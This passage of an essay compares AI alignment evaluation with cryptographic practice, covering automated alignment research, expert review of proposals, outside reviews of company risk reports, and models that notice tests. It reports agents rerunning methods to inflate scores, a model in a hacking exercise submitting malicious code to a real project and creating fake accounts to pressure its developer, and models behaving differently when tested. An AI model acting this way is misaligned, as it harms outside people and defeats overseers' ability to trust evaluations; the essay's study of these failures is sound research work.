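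The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150, enough for some to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score.

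The check for side effects was also loose. A method failed only if it clearly reduced a model's general abilities, and the test had so few questions that a drop of about 11 points could still pass. All ten winning methods made models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Outsiders have most of what they would need to try to break these methods. The models are public, Anthropic released the software that runs the agents, and each benchmark has a fixed way of scoring answers. But there is no claim about the worst case to disprove. Chen and colleagues report average scores on fixed questions and on audits with newly invented scenarios, so a prompt that still makes a treated model lie would not contradict their results. A designer could give attackers a target by claiming, for example, that the model will lie in at most 5% of conversations of up to five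 turns, whatever the user writes.

In a last experiment, the agents worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is the most relevant to real products, but outsiders cannot check it because the unfinished version is not public.

### Research proposals, where experts disagree

Much alignment research has no benchmark, so people have to judge whether an idea would work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experienced safety researchers agree on such judgments. The researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% on judgments they felt strongly about.

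To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model chose the experts' favourite in 60% of them. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work at all.

Nobody can break a proposal the way they break a cipher if experts cannot agree on what its failure would look like. Proposals could still become testable despite the low agreement. Reviewers had also misjudged many image defenses on paper, and running the code settled the disagreement. But a proposal for controlling future, more capable models may have no code to run for years.

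### Company safety claims

The claims with the highest stakes are those AI companies make about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It presents the argument as numbered claims, including "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The numbering helps critics identify exactly which step is weak. But no single experiment could refute a claim that something is very unlikely, and the report identifies one of the models it covers only as "Model 2", so outsiders cannot test that model.

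METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument at Anthropic's invitation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have formed from the public evidence alone.

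The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and ran no attacks of their own, so their criticism is closer to a referee's report than to a break. It shows that the evidence does not support full confidence, but it does not show that any model is dangerous. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

Later reviewers have had more access, but readers have not always seen more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's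 Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement that gives six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced assessments by four outside organizations, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar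 conduct (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

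Confidential access has an advantage over public breaking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. An outsider with only the finished model would miss all of this.

The disadvantage is that readers have to trust the assessors. When Carlini reported that Sabre's accuracy was about 5%, anyone who doubted it could run the code. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check evidence that Anthropic has removed. Anthropic also decides who gets access and on what terms, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed no permission to attack defensive distillation. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly how its work was limited, and METR can reveal when redactions matter, so readers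 can learn where information is missing but still can't examine it.

There is also a reasonable argument for secrecy. FAR.AI noted that the more a model knows about its overseer, the more easily it can exploit it, and future models will probably train on whatever researchers publish. But FAR.AI warned against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have often fooled models without seeing inside them, and future AI systems might be even more inventive.

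### Models that notice a test

A language model may recognize that someone is testing it and behave differently. Neither cryptanalysts nor the attackers of image defenses had to deal with this, because AES encrypts a test message the same way it encrypts a state secret, and the network that Mądry and colleagues released processes an attacker's image like any other.

A 2026 incident shows why this matters. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer.

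AISI replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked the developer. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which suggests that it had not attacked simply because it took the developer for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

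Both explanations predict the same low score, so more runs of the same scenario cannot separate them. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test resembles a defense with masked gradients, because the usual test misses a fault that is still there. Attackers of image classifiers could get around masked gradients by computing the gradient another way. Testers of language models would need scenarios that a model cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to suppress that detection, and they would have to show that the method had worked.

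A model's awareness that it is being tested also weakens Carlini's argument about chance. If the model acts differently outside tests, an attacker who fails in a test has not searched the situations that matter. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A published alignment test may lose value with each new generation of models, because descriptions of the test can enter their training data. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario. Cryptographers, by contrast, can use a published attack on every later cipher.

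### How far the practice transfers

The case for public breaking in alignment is that alignment researchers have already repeated several mistakes from image defenses, and the old remedies exposed them. Training on a test produced good scores on that test but not on a different one. Auditing tools that worked on easy models failed on hard ones. Researchers found both problems by looking for counterexamples to narrow claims, without needing a definition of alignment. Outsiders can now attack public models with planted flaws. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, so a shortage of expert attackers need not hold the work back as it did with image defenses.

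The same approach could test the oversight that FAR.AI worried about. A designer could release a reward model or a monitoring system, state which misconduct it detects and how often it raises false alarms, and invite others to train a model that evades it. Taylor and colleagues did almost exactly this with methods for detecting sandbagging.

The first reason not to expect equal care is that the claims that can be broken in public are narrow, while developers and governments mostly want to know whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has written down. A model may still be dangerous if attackers fail to refute a narrow claim about it, and the broader claim may still be true even if they succeed. Image researchers had a milder version of this problem when they used small pixel changes to stand in for real attacks.

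Outside reviewers also have less time to test AI models before they are used. Cryptographers tried to break Rijndael for more than three years before it became a standard. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in late October, when the company had already been using them for months.
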